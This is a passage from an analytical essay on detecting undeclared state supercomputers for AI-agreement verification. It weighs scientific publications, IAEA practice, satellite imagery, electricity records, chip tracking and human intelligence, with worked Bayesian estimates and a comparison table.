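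Informants described two working exascale machines in 2021, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, and papers later covered both. This overlap is only weak evidence that papers miss very little. Biologists estimate an animal population by marking some of the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch, but the method requires independent catches, and informants' accounts and papers are not independent. If people on a project feel free to talk to journalists, its scientists are probably also free to publish, while a really secret machine would appear in neither source.

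The value of finding no paper depends on how likely a paper would be if the machine existed. Take an analyst who thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has an undeclared exascale machine, searches for a year and finds nothing. The figures are only illustrative. Assume that a paper appears, and that the analyst notices it, with probability 0.9 if the machine exists, and never if it doesn't. Then the chance that the machine exists despite the silence is:

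(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) = 0.02 ÷ 0.82 = 2.4%

If the machine does classified work, the probability of a paper might be only 0.1:

(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) = 0.18 ÷ 0.98 = 18.4%

In the first case the analyst can nearly dismiss the idea. In the second, a year's search has taught the analyst almost nothing.

Further years without a paper add little evidence that a machine doesn't exist. If the chance of a paper is 0.1 a year, the estimated probability that the machine exists would take about 22 years to fall from 20% to 2.4%, even if the years were independent. Usually they aren't, because an owner who bans papers this year will probably ban them next year too. Suppose the analyst thinks the owner is equally likely to forbid papers completely or to allow them, in which case the chance of one is 0.9 a year. The first year without a paper cuts the estimate from 20% to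 12.1%, and the second cuts it to 11.2%. It never falls below 11.1%, because a lack of papers is evidence only against a machine whose owner allows them.

The probability of detecting an undeclared computer through publications also depends on whether somebody notices the paper. The Next Platform follows the field closely, yet it overlooked three prize finalists' descriptions of OceanLight for months. Automated searches would help, although they would also pick up misprints.

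A lack of publications is sometimes evidence of a secret project. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously. While serving in the army in 1942, Flerov searched foreign journals for new work on nuclear fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on it for two years. He wrote to Stalin that these countries must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union should start its own programme.

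A lack of papers made a secret programme more likely in Flerov's case, but it makes a secret machine less likely in the example. The difference is in what an analyst would expect to see if there were no secret. Fission was one of the most exciting subjects in physics, so without secrecy physicists would have kept publishing on it, but a computer that doesn't exist produces no papers. An analyst should therefore look for a break in an established pattern, such as a group that reported on each new machine and then stopped. Dongarra made this kind of inference in 2021 when he guessed that China was holding back.

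Flerov was right about the United States, but his deduction was less decisive than popular accounts suggest, because his letter supported what spies had already reported. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, says Soviet spies reported the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* adds that the army released Flerov from the front in 1943, as intelligence confirmed the Western work.

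He could also infer little about scale from the silence. He thought Germany had gone silent too, but the German project never came close to a bomb. The American silence began while the effort was still small, two years before the US Army took charge of the project in 1942.

### Hiding a machine from the literature

The simplest way to conceal a computer's identity is to leave out its name or, as users of CNIS did, its owner and city. This barely affects the paper, but it hides little if the paper also describes the processors. Leaving out the number of nodes is more effective, and most papers on Tianhe-3 do so. Chemists can omit this number without weakening their results, but it is essential for computer scientists reporting that a program runs well on 100,000 processors and for anyone who wants a Gordon Bell Prize.

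A cheating state could also have its scientists credit their results to a declared machine. Inspectors could expose this only when the reported performance exceeds what that machine can reach. Scientists could not plausibly credit OceanLight's 1.2 exaflop/s to TaihuLight, which has a peak of 0.125 exaflop/s, but a result well below that peak would raise no suspicion.

The surest way to keep papers from revealing a computer is to forbid publication, but how much the owner loses by doing so depends on what the machine is for. A ban would defeat much of the purpose of an open scientific computer. LineShine's users, for example, would have missed out on their Gordon Bell Prize and the attention of foreign colleagues. The owner would also have trouble attracting good users, because many scientists would prefer a machine they could write about. If the ban came after years of open work, the sudden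 silence might itself draw attention, as it did in 1942.

A laboratory that designs weapons or breaks codes loses much less by banning publication, because its staff already work in secret. It can ban papers from the first day, which leaves no sudden drop in publications for anyone to notice. A state that wanted a secret machine for AI could also staff it with people who already work in secret.

The Chinese case probably makes papers look more useful than they would be under an agreement. OceanLight's owner let users publish when no rule required the machine to be declared, so a paper could not embarrass anyone. If the same paper were proof of a violation, a government would have good reason to review manuscripts before publication. Papers would then mostly reveal violations by states that were careless or whose ministries did not coordinate.

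### How the IAEA uses scientific papers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has long experience with this problem. It once concentrated on whether states' declarations were correct. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and the IAEA then began to check whether declarations were complete as well. In May 1997 its board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and better access, as *Introduction to the JNMM Special Issue on Open Source and Geospatial Information* recounts.

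IAEA analysts now compare states' declarations with scientific literature, among other sources. *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (2014), a conference abstract, explains that papers and patents help analysts understand what technology a state has. The Additional Protocol strengthens this comparison because it requires states to declare certain nuclear research even when no nuclear material is involved. If scientists publish such research and their government hasn't declared it, the paper conflicts with the declaration.

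Such a conflict doesn't prove a violation, but it entitles the IAEA to ask the state about it. Under the Protocol, inspectors may seek a visit, called complementary access, to resolve a question about whether a declaration is correct and complete. They must let the state explain first, unless delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, and they usually give at least 24 hours' notice. Papers can help here too. Kips, Stern and colleagues (2017), in *Open Source Information Analysis to Support IAEA Complementary Access Activities*, write that public information helps the agency's evaluation groups choose which places to visit.

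Egypt is a well-documented case. It had not accepted the Additional Protocol, so the IAEA worked under its older agreement with the country. According to the Arms Control Association, the inquiry began with documents that current and former officials of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority had published. The IAEA raised the matter in September 2004 and then inspected Egyptian facilities several times. In February 2005, it reported that Egypt had failed to declare, among other things, 67 kilograms of an imported uranium compound, 3 kilograms of uranium metal and some irradiation experiments (Goldschmidt 2009, Carnegie Endowment). Egypt blamed "differing interpretations" of its obligations.

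Egypt's scientists, like OceanLight's users, had published under their own names. The IAEA had the right to demand an explanation and send inspectors, which readers of the OceanLight papers don't have. An agreement on computers would need the same right, and a rule that a credible paper is enough to invoke it. Most of the uncertainty about OceanLight's location and the size of Tianhe-3 would disappear if inspectors could question the owners and check their answers on site.

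A duty to declare can also lead states to admit undeclared activities without an investigation. South Korea disclosed past undeclared experiments in 2004 as it prepared to adopt its Additional Protocol, according to Goldschmidt.

Even with these powers, the IAEA struggles to establish that a state has declared all its nuclear material. In 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 others, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material.

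Another danger is that a state could plant exaggerated papers to look stronger or to waste inspectors' time. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* warns that deliberate disinformation could corrupt the analysis of public sources, including scientific literature. The arithmetic checks that worked on the OceanLight papers would catch a clumsy forgery, but they would miss one in which a skilled forger had made the numbers agree.

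### Other ways to find a large computer

Satellites can find a large computer by its cooling equipment, without anybody's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At a site a tenth of that size, the equipment resembles a hospital's. In a test, a program that another researcher had trained to spot data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100s rests on that one analysis.

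By this standard, the Chinese machines should be visible, since LineShine draws about 42 megawatts and OceanLight reportedly draws 35. An Nvidia cluster with the same AI capacity would need far less electricity and be harder to see.

Seeing a building is easier than knowing what is in it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and a government supercomputer might look like any of them. Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centres, usually starts from news reports or permits and then searches satellite images of the area. It has covered at least one large Chinese site, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in a November 2026 report listed in *AI data centers*. But it told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that some sites are too obscure to appear in any source, and that many sites below 100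 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. OceanLight and LineShine are both below 100 megawatts. Epoch AI also noted that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it.

Electricity records can reveal much smaller computers. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less at night. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load of at least 50 kilowatts, only six had demand that steady. Utilities already look for hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, the power company BC Hydro compared the electricity entering its lines with the total on its customers' meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing power. By Parshall's estimate, there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts, and the company cut the theft by more than 80%.

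A computer behind a large factory's electricity meter is harder to find, but few factories are large enough to hide an exascale machine. Parshall considers a cluster of 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts, close to OceanLight's reported power draw, and assumes that it would go unnoticed only at a site that uses at least five times as much power. About fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much, few enough for inspectors to visit them all.

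This approach requires someone to hand over the electricity records. Parshall was thinking of private evaders, whom a government and its utilities would be trying to catch. China's grid companies belong to the state, so if the state were hiding a computer, it could withhold or alter the data. It could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts.

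Chip tracking follows processors from the factory, so it doesn't require searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could reduce the unexplained remainder to about a million. The MIRI draft argues that even classified programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels.

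Supply-chain tracking works better for Nvidia clusters than for the machines in the Chinese papers. Tracking Nvidia chips is practical because a few companies dominate their supply chain, including the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the high-bandwidth memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Chinese machines use domestic processors, so the records that would reveal them are probably in China, and inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories. They would also need old production records, because monitoring new chips wouldn't reveal existing computers.

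People who work on a secret computer may know everything inspectors want to learn. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They class satellite images and public information, which would include scientific papers, only as supplements because a determined state could get around them. But they say it is unclear how effective any of the three human layers would be, since a state can limit the work to a small group of trusted people. AI may also reduce the number of staff such a project needs.

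OceanLight's history partly supports their ranking. The Next Platform's first informant came four months before the paper by Li and colleagues, and only informants supplied a Linpack score, but nobody could check their figures.

The table compares the methods for a single machine of OceanLight's size.

| Method | Does it exist? | How large is it? | Where is it? | What is it used for? | How a state could defeat it |
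|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Strong evidence, if users publish | Often within about 10% | Weak evidence | Published work only | Forbid publication |
| Satellite images | A large site, but not always its purpose | Rough estimate from cooling | Exact | Almost nothing | Build underground or inside a factory |
| Electricity records | A large, steady load | Power consumption only | Exact | Some clues from the pattern of use | Withhold the data or generate power on site |
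| Chip records | Good evidence for tracked chips | Number of chips | Often only the buyer | Almost nothing | Use untracked domestic chips |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Depends on the source | Depends on the source | Depends on the source | Possibly detailed | Employ few people and watch them |

The methods are most useful together. A satellite image of a 35-megawatt building would not show that it contains OceanLight, and the OceanLight papers don't give an address. Combining the two would give inspectors a short list of places to visit.

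### Whether national intelligence would find the large sites

Many writers on AI agreements are confident that a single large site could not stay hidden. Parshall says such a site would be easy to identify by satellite and similar means, and worries instead about networks of hundreds of small sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centres as "costly to conceal". *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, a 2026 article that proposes placing inspectors inside AI companies, argues that chip makers' sales records would expose any large gap, with satellite images and electricity use as an extra check. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is optimistic about detecting even scattered networks, arguing that one would need technicians at tens of thousands of sites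 and that a state could never be sure all of them would keep quiet.

Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident. They think a site with 10,000 H100s is mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it, but they can't rule out actively concealed sites with 10,000 or even 100,000. OceanLight and LineShine are near the bottom of that range in AI capacity, but their power consumption would make them harder to hide. A commenter on the slowdown article objected that inspectors can't enter a site the government has classified, and that security agencies will resist giving up an important technology. The reply was that a refusal would itself justify pressure or sabotage, as with nuclear enrichment plants. That reply applies only to sites that have already been identified.

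The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because the optimists are mostly thinking of a building that looks like a data centre. They are probably right about exascale machines in plain view. But if a state put one inside a steelworks, used its own chips and controlled the electricity records, most of the optimists' methods would fail and only people could reveal it.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that any deal depends on intelligence, because states can rely on technical verification only if they are highly confident that the other side has no large unreported data centres. It wants US agencies to track foreign computing power as they track nuclear material in support of the IAEA. This division of labour has a precedent in nuclear verification, where the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, according to Baker and colleagues.

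There is no public record of how well those agencies already detect undeclared computers. The United States restricted the organisations behind OceanLight and Tianhe-3 a month after the reported Linpack runs. American officials may have known about the runs, but they could also have acted on public information alone, because China had already shown its prototypes openly. Agencies rarely publish their successes and can't count the machines they have missed, so their detection rate is as uncertain as the rate for papers.
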